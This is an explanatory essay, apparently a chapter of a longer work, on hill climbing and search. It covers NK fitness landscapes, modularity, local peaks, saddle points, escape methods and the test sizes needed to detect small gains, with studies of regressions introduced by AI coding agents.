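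Adjusting the step length works only under certain conditions. Beyer and Schwefel point out that a sufficiently small step must succeed more than a fifth of the time. On a sharp ridge it may not, because most directions lead down however short the step is, and a program that follows the rule then keeps shortening its steps until it stops far from the top. They also note that some problems have a smallest possible change. For example, a planner looking for the shortest route through a set of cities can't reorder them by half a move. Nobody can flip less than one switch on the panel either, so its success rate has to fall. The smallest edit to program code is a single character, and even that can do a great deal of damage, so an AI agent that changes code can't always protect its success rate by making smaller changes.

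### A random direction against the gradient

Rechenberg's rule sets the length of the step, but the direction is random. For a short step, the score rises by roughly the steepness of the slope times *r* times the cosine of the angle between the step and the steepest direction. A step along the gradient has a cosine of 1. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√*n* in size, by the same reasoning that gave Fisher's formula, so a random step changes the score by about 10% as much as a gradient step in 100 dimensions, 0.1% as much in a million and 0.003% as much in a billion. Half of random steps point downhill. A hill climber that discards them gains on average about 0.4/√*n* as much per try as a program that takes steps of the same length along the gradient.

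For longer steps, the disadvantage grows from √*n* to *n*. If a random step is much longer than *d*/√*n*, its sideways part outweighs its useful part. Only about 1/√*n* of that length goes the right way, so a try covers roughly *d*/*n*. Halving the distance takes about 3.4*n* tries, which is 340 in 100 dimensions and 3.4 million in a million. On Fisher's round hill, the gradient points straight at the best version, and one step of the right length would get there. Real landscapes are seldom round, so the gradient usually points to one side of the peak and the program needs many steps. But the number of steps depends on the shape of the landscape and doesn't automatically grow with the number of dimensions.

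This advantage would disappear if finding the gradient took *n* separate tests. A barista who wants to know the slope for every knob has to turn each one slightly and brew another cup. But a neural network is a long chain of known formulas, so the training program can work backwards from the error at the end and calculate the slopes for all the weights together. This takes only a few times as much computing as testing the network once, even if there are billions of weights, which is the main reason engineers train neural networks with gradients. Fisher's success rate therefore describes random nudges to a network's weights, not training.

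Part of Fisher's argument still applies to directed changes, because they usually have some unplanned effects. Training programs, for instance, normally estimate the gradient from a small sample of examples, so each step contains some random error. Suppose a change moves the system a distance *s* towards the best version, as planned, and a distance *q* in some unplanned direction. In a space with very many dimensions, the unplanned movement is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the planned one, so

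new distance² ≈ (*d* − *s*)² + *q*²

and the change helps only if *q*² < 2*ds* − *s*². With *s* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, that requires a distance greater than about 0.5. Closer in, the same kind of change does harm, though its planned part is as good as before. The essay about the alien watch made the outcome depend on which part is larger, but here the planned part can be ten times smaller than the unplanned part and still win if the system is far enough from its best version.

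Shorter steps also help here. If *s* and *q* are both halved, the change still helps down to a distance of about 0.25. This is partly why engineers commonly shorten the steps late in training.

Averaging several changes also helps, because their planned parts point the same way and their unplanned parts mostly cancel. Averaging four changes like the ones above leaves *s* at 0.01 but cuts *q* to 0.05, so the averaged change improves the system at distances above about 0.13. At a distance of 0.3, each of the four changes would make the system worse on its own, and a keep-or-discard loop that tested them one at a time would discard them all, but their average would improve the system. Beyer and Schwefel describe the same effect in evolutionary algorithms that average the best of many random variants, and call it "genetic repair".

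## When the parts of a system depend on one another

Flipping a switch on the panel of 100 moves the score by one point and has no effect on the other 99 switches. In most real systems, the parts depend on one another more. On an espresso machine, a finer grind slows the water, so a different temperature may now give the best coffee. Minsky's Parallel Processing Paradox addresses such cases, stating that changes do more unintended damage when a system's parts are closely connected.

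### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model in which a researcher can adjust how much the parts of a system interact. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes a system of *N* parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts, and the system's score is the average of these contributions. The model draws a part's contribution at random for each of the 2<sup>*K*+1</sup> possible combinations of those states. These random numbers stand in for interactions too complicated to work out one by one.

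Their smallest example has three parts, each of which depends on both of the others (*N* = 3, *K* = 2).

| Version | Part 1 contributes | Part 2 contributes | Part 3 contributes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
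| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose the system is at 111 and an engineer switches part 3 to 0. Part 3's contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but part 1's drops from 0.7 to 0.6 and part 2's from 0.9 to 0.7, so the score falls from 0.70 to 0.63. The other two single changes lower the score even more, so 111 is a local peak, even though 100 scores 0.83. Getting from 111 to 100 means switching parts 2 and 3 together.

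The point a hill climber reaches can depend on the order in which it tries changes. From 000, it reaches 100 in one step if it tries part 1 first. If it tries part 3 first, it moves to 001. The only way up from there is through 011 to 111, where it stops.

### Both of Minsky's paradoxes in one formula

Changing one part of an NK system affects *K* + 1 contributions on average: its own and those of the *K* parts that depend on it. Take a version that scores *W*, and suppose nobody has tested its neighbours. A random change replaces *K* + 1 of its *N* contributions with new random numbers, which average 0.5, so

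expected change in score = (*K* + 1)(0.5 − *W*)/*N*

When the score is above 0.5, a change lowers it on average. The expected loss grows with *W*, as the Optimization Paradox implies, and with *K*, as the Parallel Processing Paradox implies. With 20 parts and a score of 0.7, the average change lowers the score by 0.01 if the parts are independent and by 0.2 if they all interact.

A hill climber discards harmful changes, so its progress depends more on the success rate than on the average effect of a change. The next table gives approximate success rates for a system of 20 parts.

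| Score | No interaction (*K* = 0) | Some interaction (*K* = 4) | Full interaction (*K* = 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 28% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 11% | 0.1% |

Interaction between parts matters a great deal in a good version of a system but not in a mediocre one, because a change that redraws many contributions at once is unlikely to leave a good version's total as high as before.

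### From independent parts to full interaction

When *K* = 0, each part has a better state and a worse one, regardless of the states of the others. So there is only one peak, and every worse version has an uphill path to it. A random starting version has about half its parts in the worse state, so the climb takes about *N*/2 steps, and each step leaves one fewer improvement to find. This is the same as the switch panel, except that some switches improve the system more than others.

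When *K* = *N* − 1, changing any part redraws every contribution, so a version's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) derives the average number of local peaks, which are versions that beat all *N* of their neighbours. A version and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the best of the group, so each version has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being a peak. There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> versions altogether, which gives an average of 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1) local peaks, or 2 for three parts, as in the example above, and about 50,000 for 20 parts.

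Improvements also run out much faster. Suppose the current version is better than half of all versions, so about half its neighbours are better still. The climber takes the first better neighbour it finds, which could rank anywhere in the top half. On average it lands at the three-quarters mark, where only a quarter of the new neighbours are better, and the next improvement takes it to the seven-eighths mark. Each improvement roughly halves the success rate and doubles the number of tries needed for the next one, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and so on. After four improvements, the success rate has fallen from 50% to about 3%. In a system of 20 independent parts with half of them wrong, it would have fallen only to 30%.

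The climb is likely to end once the share of better neighbours falls to about 1/*N*, because there are only *N* neighbours to try. If each step halves that share, getting there takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* steps, which Kauffman and Levin give as an upper limit on the average. The actual average is closer to the natural logarithm, ln *N*, according to *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015). It is lower because a lucky step sometimes covers most of the remaining distance to the top. For 1,000 parts, the two formulas give 10 steps and 7. A climber that tests every neighbour and moves to the best one stops even sooner, after 1.7 steps on average in a large system, but it finishes slightly higher.

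Kauffman and Weinberger simulated the cases in between. These are their averages for 96 parts arranged in a ring, with each part depending on its nearest neighbours.

| *K* | Steps to a local peak | Score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 19.3 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

With heavy interaction, the climber stops early and not far above the 0.5 that a random version scores on average. With full interaction, its final score falls as the system grows, from about 0.65 for 16 parts to 0.58 for 96. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a "complexity catastrophe". An average of many random numbers is usually close to 0.5, so outstanding versions are rare, and a climber tests too few versions to find one. The best possible version doesn't seem to get worse as the system grows, but small steps seldom reach versions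 that good.

It is hard to tell how much interaction a real system has. During an infection, the immune system improves its antibodies through mutation and selection, typically in six to eight mutations. Kauffman and Weinberger reproduced that number by setting *K* to about 40, but they chose *K* to fit. Full interaction would have fitted about as well, because the relevant stretch of DNA has about 1,000 neighbours by Kauffman and Levin's count, and full interaction then predicts about ln 1,000, or 7, mutations.

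### Side effects that do no harm

The formula reflects a more general argument. The parts of a good system work better together than they would by chance, because a designer or natural selection has tuned them. An unplanned side effect is unrelated to that tuning, so it tends to move the parts it affects back towards average. This argument assumes that the side effect changes something that matters to the score and was already better than average.

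The first assumption fails when a system has slack. A cable that can carry three times its load still holds after losing a tenth of its strength. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured slack in software by randomly deleting, copying or swapping pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of these edits left the programs passing all their tests, and no program fell below 21.2%. Some of these edits were harmless, such as swapping two steps that work in either order. Others may have done damage that the tests missed, though the figure depended only slightly on how much of the code the tests covered. A program that already passes every test can't score any higher, so the success rate of edits is zero, even though more than a third of random edits don't lower the score.

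The second assumption fails for parts that nobody has tuned. If programmers have checked only that a program gives the right answers, an edit could easily make it faster by accident. Side effects can also repair faults that nobody has noticed. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, held back the tests that would have revealed them, and generated 5,000 edited versions that still passed the ordinary tests. In eight of the programs, at least one edited version fixed the bug. A program counted even if only one version in 5,000 fixed its bug, so the experiment shows that lucky side effects happen, but not that they are common.

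### Repairs that break something else

Bug fixes are directed changes, but they still go wrong fairly often. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, estimated that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the figure has exceeded 20% for very complex and badly structured programs. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes to four large operating systems and found that at least 15 to 24% were incorrect. Their figure is higher partly because it also includes fixes that failed to remove the original bug.

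Programmers did worst on concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. They got 39% of those fixes wrong. That fits Minsky's principle, though concurrency bugs are also unusually hard to reproduce and test. Unfamiliarity with the code contributed too. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the programmer had never worked on the affected files.

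Careful review doesn't remove the problem. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, publish "stable" updates that should contain only "obviously correct and tested" fixes. *Revisiting stable-kernel regressions* (Corbet, 2020) reports that users have complained about *regressions* in these updates for nearly as long as the updates have existed. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) concludes that one can't tell for certain from the project's records whether Linux developers fix bugs faster than they add them.

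AI agents now make many such edits in a row, often with nobody checking in between. *TDAD* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for coding agents count solved problems and report regressions incidentally, if at all. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured regressions directly by giving ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, on the code the agent had left behind, and the agent never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. In 23 to 43% of attempts, depending on the agent, its work on a later request broke a test that had been passing. Newer models did better, with the figure falling from 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Opus 5 and 23% for Opus 5.5.

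Agents completed only 51% of the chains, but the code doesn't seem to have become steadily harder to change. A failure rate of 3 to 6% per request, compounded over 20 requests, is enough to explain why only 39% of attempts were flawless. Agent-written code that had passed the tests was also nearly as good a base for further work as human code. Success rates on the next request differed by at most four percentage points.

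Undetected mistakes made later changes harder. Requests on broken code failed about twice as often as requests on clean code. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when none of the earlier requests they built on had failed, and on 61% when three or more had failed. Difficult projects have more failures, which accounts for some of that gap. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

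Cuadron and Gupta told agents when their work had failed and gave them one chance to fix it. This raised the share of completed chains to 59%, but it also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed.

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models maintain real projects for up to 20 rounds and looked for a trend over time. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression tended to affect fewer tests for 11 of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents dealt with the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error. But counts of 12 and 11 out of 20 are weak evidence of any trend, since 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

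Deng and colleagues, cited in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), found a steeper decline, with pass rates falling from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code across 98 milestones. But as Cuadron and Gupta point out, such tests carry failed work forward, so they can't separate the difficulty of extending a large program from the difficulty of building on mistakes.

### Dividing the system into modules

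Minsky's remedy was to split a system into parts that can evolve separately. He suggested that this could be why animals have organs. An organ has relatively few connections to the rest of the body, so a change inside it does less damage elsewhere. Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, had made a similar argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups.

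The earlier example of the engineer shows how much this can help. With 1,000 passing tests, only 0.4% of the engineer's changes repaired their target without breaking anything. If the system were divided into ten modules with 100 tests each, and a change could break tests only in its own module, that share would rise to 36%. The separation needn't be perfect. If a change also had a 0.005% chance of breaking each of the 900 tests in other modules, compared with 0.5% for each test in its own, the share would still be 35%.

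Modules also remove most of the local peaks. Nowak and Krug describe a version of the NK model in which parts interact fully within a block and not at all between blocks. A block of four parts has 2<sup>4</sup>/5 = 3.2 peaks on average. Any combination of one peak from each block is a peak of the whole system, so 20 parts in five such blocks have about 3.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 336 peaks, compared with about 50,000 if all 20 parts interact. Someone who knows where the blocks are can test all 16 versions of each block instead of climbing, and so find the best of more than a million versions of the whole system in 80 tests.

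Hill climbing doesn't reliably produce modules by itself, because it selects the version that scores best now, even if a more modular one would be easier to improve later. Kashtan and Alon showed this in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005) by evolving simulated electronic circuits. With a fixed goal, the circuits usually became tangled. When the goal switched every 20 generations between tasks built from the same subtasks, the circuits developed a module for each subtask and could adapt quickly after each switch. Clune, Mouret and Lipson found another way to produce modules in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013). They gave simulated networks a small penalty for each connection, and modules evolved even though the task stayed the same.

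Modularity has drawbacks. A module that can't rely on another's inner workings may have to repeat some of the other's work, and an improvement that spans two modules requires changes to both. Some interaction is also useful. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, climbers reached higher scores when each part depended on two others than when the parts were independent, because interaction gives each part more possible contributions and so raises the best ones.

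In a system of 20 parts, the best version scores on average about 0.67 if the parts don't interact, 0.75 if they interact only within five blocks of four, and 0.80 if they all interact. Dividing a fully interacting system into these blocks therefore lowers the best possible score by about 0.05. But a hill climber on the fully interacting landscape usually stops at about 0.64, so it gains from the division unless it can leave local peaks.

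## Where hill climbing stops, and ways past it

A hill climber that has tried 10,000 random changes without success may have reached a local peak, where no single change helps. Or improvements may just be rare, in which case it will eventually find one if it keeps trying. The failures alone don't show which is true, because if exactly one change in 10,000 helps, 10,000 random tries still miss it about 37% of the time. Testing every possible single change would show whether any of them helps. This is easy on a panel of 100 switches but impractical for a large program, because there are far too many ways to edit it.

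Whether a version is a local peak also depends on what counts as one change. In the earlier three-part system, 111 is no longer a peak if the engineer can change two parts together.

### Ridges, false peaks and mesas

Suppose two knobs on the espresso machine set the temperature *t* and the grind *g*, each from 1 to 10, and the tasters' mark is

50 + *t* + *g* − 3|*t* − *g*|

With both knobs at 3, the mark is 56. Turning either knob up to 4 lowers it to 54, but turning both up raises it to 58. The ten versions with *t* = *g* form a ridge that climbs from 52 to 70, and each is a local peak, so a barista who turns one knob at a time stops at the first of these peaks they reach. Even if the knobs turned smoothly and the barista could turn both at once, only about a tenth of directions from the ridge would lead up, however short the step. With a single control that moved both knobs together,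 the barista could climb the ridge one step at a time.

Biologists call this kind of interaction, in which two changes do harm separately but help together, *reciprocal sign epistasis*. A landscape of on-off parts can have more than one peak only if it contains at least one such pair (Kaznatcheev, 2013, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*). But the pair doesn't guarantee a second peak, because a population may be able to gain a third mutation that makes the other two changes helpful one at a time, then lose it afterwards.

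Long before he wrote about the Optimization Paradox, Minsky accepted in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that a climber on an unsatisfactory local peak must try larger changes. But he doubted that false peaks were the main obstacle to machine learning. He thought that on really difficult problems, it was usually harder to find any significant peak at all. He described a "Mesa Phenomenon", in which a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one. The landscape is then mostly flat, and small steps amount to aimless wandering.

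A panel of 20 switches shows how much a plateau can slow a search. If the score is the number of correct switches, a hill climber that starts with all of them wrong needs about 72 tries on average. If the score is 1 when every switch is right and 0 otherwise, random flipping takes more than a million. *A Solution to the Challenge of Optimization on "Golf-Course"-Like Fitness Landscapes* is named after such cases, where the score is flat everywhere except at the hole and so gives the search no guidance until it gets there.

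The two panels have the same best version and allow the same changes, so a finer score can turn a mesa into a slope. Neural network training relies on this. The training program usually gives a network a better score for raising the probability of the right answer, even while its first choice is still wrong.

### Climbs that take too long to finish

A climb can be impractically long even if an improvement is always available. Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced the landscape picture in 1932, had assumed that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak. In the next table, a climber tests three switches from left to right and flips the first one that raises the score.

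| Step | Version | Score | Switches that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 011 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 111 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 101 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 001 | 7 | 0 |

The climber visits all eight versions, though flipping the third switch at the start would have taken it straight to the top. In the first four rows, it completes the climb for the first two switches. Turning on the third switch reverses the order of their scores, so the climber goes back through the same four combinations, still gaining a point at each step. Each added switch doubles the number of versions visited in this way, and with 20 switches the climb takes 1,048,575 steps. Averaged over all the versions, half of all changes raise the score. The success rate therefore shows how soon the climber will find the next improvement, but not how many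 more it needs.

The mathematicians Klee and Minty used this doubling trick in the 1970s. Their construction needs dense interactions, but Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026) found a much simpler one in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*. Its switches interact only in pairs, in small groups that share one central switch. With 101 switches, the longest climb takes 335,544,311 steps, though every starting version also has a climb of at most 302 steps. If the interactions formed a tree, with no closed loops, no climb on 101 switches could take more than 5,151 steps.

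A climber that always takes the largest available gain avoids many of these detours, but not all. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) linked groups of eight switches in a chain. Every uphill route from one starting version of this chain is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among the improvements helps there.

Computer scientists use a class of problems called PLS (*polynomial local search*) to study how hard it is to find a local peak. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a starting version, calculate any version's score, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. Each step is therefore easy, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. A problem is *PLS-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer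 scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Kaznatcheev showed that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when each part depends on two others. If PLS-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as is commonly believed, no fast method can find a local peak on all such landscapes, even if it makes large jumps or builds a model of the landscape. Even if that belief is wrong, some of these landscapes have starting versions from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev also adapted a theorem by Matoušek and Szabó to show that evolution can be very slow on a landscape with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. A path of at most *n* steps, where *n* is the number of parts, leads to the peak from every version, but a population that takes random improvements almost always follows a far longer one.

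These are all worst cases that mathematicians built to be difficult. Typical NK landscapes are much easier, as the short climbs in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations show. Kaznatcheev replies that biologists have no sound evidence for the random numbers they put into such models, so an average over them may not describe nature either.

A climb also can't have more steps than there are different scores above its starting point, because every step raises the score. An AI agent that keeps an edit only if it increases how many of 100 tests pass can keep at most 100 edits. An exponentially long climb therefore needs a very finely graded score, and its average step covers a tiny share of the total rise. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev suggests that organisms on landscapes with such long climbs could go on improving indefinitely without reaching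 a peak, even in a constant environment.

### Saddle points in neural networks

The gradient is zero at a local peak and also at a *saddle point*, which is the highest point in some directions and the lowest in others, like a mountain pass. Suppose that at a point where the gradient is zero, the ground is equally likely to curve up or down in each of *n* independent directions. The chance that it curves down in all of them, making a peak, is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 1 in 4 for two directions, about 1 in 1,000 for ten, and about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

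Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, made this argument more carefully, using results from statistical physics. In the random landscapes that physicists had analysed, the directions are not fair coin tosses. The lower the score at such a point, the larger the share of directions that curve up. Poor points are therefore almost always saddles, and true local peaks tend to score nearly as well as the best version. Dauphin and colleagues found the same relation between score and curvature in a small network trained on reduced images. (Researchers usually plot the network's error instead of its score, so they call these peaks local minima.)

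A saddle doesn't end training, but it can delay it for a long time. Close to the saddle, the slope in an upward-curving direction is proportional to the distance already travelled, *u*, so each gradient step changes *u* to

(1 + ηλ)*u*

where λ is the curvature and η sets the length of the step, as before. With ηλ = 0.01, a network that starts a millionth of a unit away takes about 1,400 steps to move one unit. With a tenth of that curvature, it takes about 14,000. Until then the score hardly changes, and the network can seem to have reached a peak.

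Random changes do much worse. At a saddle in 100 dimensions, the score might curve up in ten directions and down equally sharply in the other 90. A short random step moves in all 100 directions at once, so it raises the score only about four times in ten billion. A random hill climber would almost certainly stop there as if it were a peak, whereas a gradient method with a little noise would drift away.

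Later work mostly confirms that networks get past saddles, though not always quickly. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) summarizes the main results. Training from a random start almost never ends at a saddle where the surface curves upward in some direction. Without noise, passing a series of these saddles can still take exponentially long, but suitable noise makes escape efficient. Some saddles in deeper networks are flatter, and even their curvature may not indicate a way up.

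Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long a network stays at one of these flatter saddles when some of its layers start with very small weights. Making those starting weights ten times smaller makes the delay about ten times longer with three such layers, and about 100 times longer with four. Their experiments agreed closely with the theory, which covers only the first escape.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose that networks of several types learn simple solutions first and move from saddle to saddle towards more complex ones. On this account, the score stays almost level for long periods between sharp rises, so a slowdown may come just before rapid progress. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that deep networks behave this way throughout training. According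 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is also uncertain whether this behaviour is connected to how parts of realistic language models specialize.

### Ways off a local peak

The simplest way to leave a local peak is to start again from a random version. In the three-part system, a climber that always moves to its best neighbour reaches the higher peak, 100, from five of the eight possible starts, so at least one of three random starts will lead there about 95% of the time. But each restart throws away all earlier progress, and on a landscape with thousands of peaks, most new climbs end on another mediocre peak.

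*Simulated annealing* works from the current version but sometimes accepts a worse one. The program accepts a drop of size Δ with probability e<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that it gradually lowers. To get from 111 to 100, the system has to pass through 110, which scores 0.07 less than 111 and 0.20 less than 100. At *T* = 0.05, the program accepts the step down from 111 about 25% of the time, but the step back down from 100 only about 2%. Lower peaks are often easier to leave, so the search tends to settle on higher ones. However, the program spends a long time testing poor versions, and the chance of accepting a drop falls exponentially with its size. Annealing also suits a simulation better than a working system, such as a bank's software, that must perform well every day.

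*Neutral drift* avoids the drop by accepting changes that leave the score the same. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* explains that biologists call a connected set of equally fit versions a *neutral network*. Drifting through it gives the searcher new neighbours to test. Suppose a program allows 1,000 edits and 370 of them are harmless, roughly the share that Schulte and colleagues measured. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of edits, about 301,000 contain at least one harmless edit. The searcher can make that edit first and then test the other, without keeping a worse version. Most of these pairs will be useless, though, and the drift may build up damage that the tests don't detect.

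Larger jumps can cross a valley in one move, but the number of possible jumps grows very quickly with their size. A panel of 100 switches has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. The (1+1) EA, which flips each switch with probability 1/100, takes about 27,000 tries on average to flip one particular pair and nothing else, and about 2.7 million for a particular three. Evolution doesn't reliably find the best mutation rate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on rugged landscapes, mutation rates that were free to evolve usually became too low for the best long-term progress. Recombination makes large jumps by mixing parts of two existing versions. These parts already work in the versions they came from, but they may not work together.

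An archive lets a search return to an earlier version instead of starting from nothing. In the three-part example, a climber stuck at 111 could go back to a stored copy of 000 and take the one-step route to 100. An archive also preserves variety, which a search for improvement alone tends to destroy, as *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* points out. Some AI agents that modify their own code use archives for this reason. The drawback is that fewer tries start from the best version, only 2% if the search picks at random among 50 stored versions.

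Duplicating a part lets the system keep working while the search goes on. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and if one copy still does the old job, mutations in the other may do little harm. The spare can pass through versions that would have been fatal if it were the only copy. Engineers do the same on purpose when they build a new payment system while the old one keeps taking payments.

The organism or company has to maintain both copies, and a spare that nobody tests soon stops working. If 37% of random edits are harmless, and that share stays the same as edits accumulate, only about one copy in 20,000 still works after ten edits. Engineers can prevent this by testing the spare separately, but natural selection can't protect a function that the organism doesn't yet use.

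### The Investment Principle

Minsky's Investment Principle describes a similar trap for people. They neglect alternatives to a method that already works, most of all when a new method gives poor results until they master it.

Suppose a worker completes 10 tasks a day with a familiar method. A new method allows only 6 at first, but with practice the number rises steadily to 14 over 60 days. After a trial of a week or two, the worker would reject it. With a longer trial, the worker falls 60 tasks behind by day 30 and catches up on day 60, then completes 4 extra tasks a day. If the old method allowed 12 tasks a day, the worker would fall 135 tasks behind and not catch up until day 120. Improving the old method thus increases the temporary loss from switching and reduces the later gain, even though the new method is as good as before.

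On a local peak, every nearby version really is worse. A new method, by contrast, may seem worse only because the user hasn't practiced it, so a longer trial can reveal its value. But practice doesn't make every method that starts badly worthwhile, and nobody knows in advance which ones are worth practicing. Minsky offered the principle without measurements of how often people abandon good alternatives too early.

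Organizations can reduce the risk by keeping both methods in use for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that this kind of temporary variety helps groups solve difficult problems. In the example with 10 tasks a day, a firm with ten workers would fall 600 tasks behind if they all switched at once, but only 60 if one tried the new method first.

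## Small gains are expensive to detect

Most real scores are noisy, unlike those in the earlier hill-climbing examples, so one measurement may not show whether a change helped. The same coffee may get 71 from the tasters one day and 68 the next, and a language model that answers 510 of 1,000 questions correctly might get only 495 right out of another 1,000. Each change therefore needs enough testing to tell a real gain from luck, and smaller gains need more.

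### Half the gain, four times the testing

Suppose an old and a new version of a system each answer *n* questions, drawn separately from one large pool. If σ² is the variance of the score on a single question, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2σ²/*n*).

A common rule treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good versions differ by that much only 5% of the time, counting differences in both directions. Researchers usually also want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, which they call 80% *power*. A measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value about 20% of the time, so the true gain δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

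δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Detecting a gain of δ between two versions of a system takes about 15.7σ²/δ² questions per version, where σ² is the variance of the score on a single question. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) rounds the 15.7 up to 16. Near 50% accuracy, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each version has to answer about 3.92/δ² questions. That is about 1,570 questions for a gain of 5 percentage points, 39,200 for 1 point and 980,000 for 0.2 points.

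If testing takes up nearly all the time, the time per try grows as 1/*g*², where *g* is the gain per success. Progress per hour is then proportional to the success rate times *g*³, so halving the gain per success cuts progress per hour to an eighth, even if the success rate stays the same.

### Testing both versions on the same questions

Giving both versions the same questions prevents one from getting an easier set by chance. Only the questions that exactly one version answers correctly then affect the comparison. If these make up a share *q* of the test, detecting a gain of δ takes about 7.84*q*/δ² questions.

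| Gain | Separate questions, per version | Same questions, versions differ on 10% | Same questions, versions differ on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 310 | impossible |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,840 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 | 196,000 | 39,200 |

(The gain can't be larger than the share of questions on which the versions differ.)

The number of test questions needed grows more slowly if smaller gains come from changes that affect fewer answers. Suppose a change fixes three answers for every one it breaks, so that it affects four answers for a net gain of two. At that ratio, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 300 questions and detecting a 0.2-point gain takes about 7,800. A gain 25 times smaller therefore needs about 25 times as many questions, instead of the 625 times as many it would need if the share of affected answers stayed the same.

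Language models lose some of this advantage because their answers to the same question vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller, but generating them takes more computing time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, but many published comparisons give no error bars. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Published error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half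 what it should be, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 33% of the time.

### When few of the candidates help

Even a sound test accepts some useless changes, and these make up a larger share of the accepted changes when fewer candidates help. Suppose a test accepts 80% of the changes that help and 5% of those that make no difference. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

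| Candidates that help | Helpful changes accepted | Useless changes accepted | Accepted changes that are real improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

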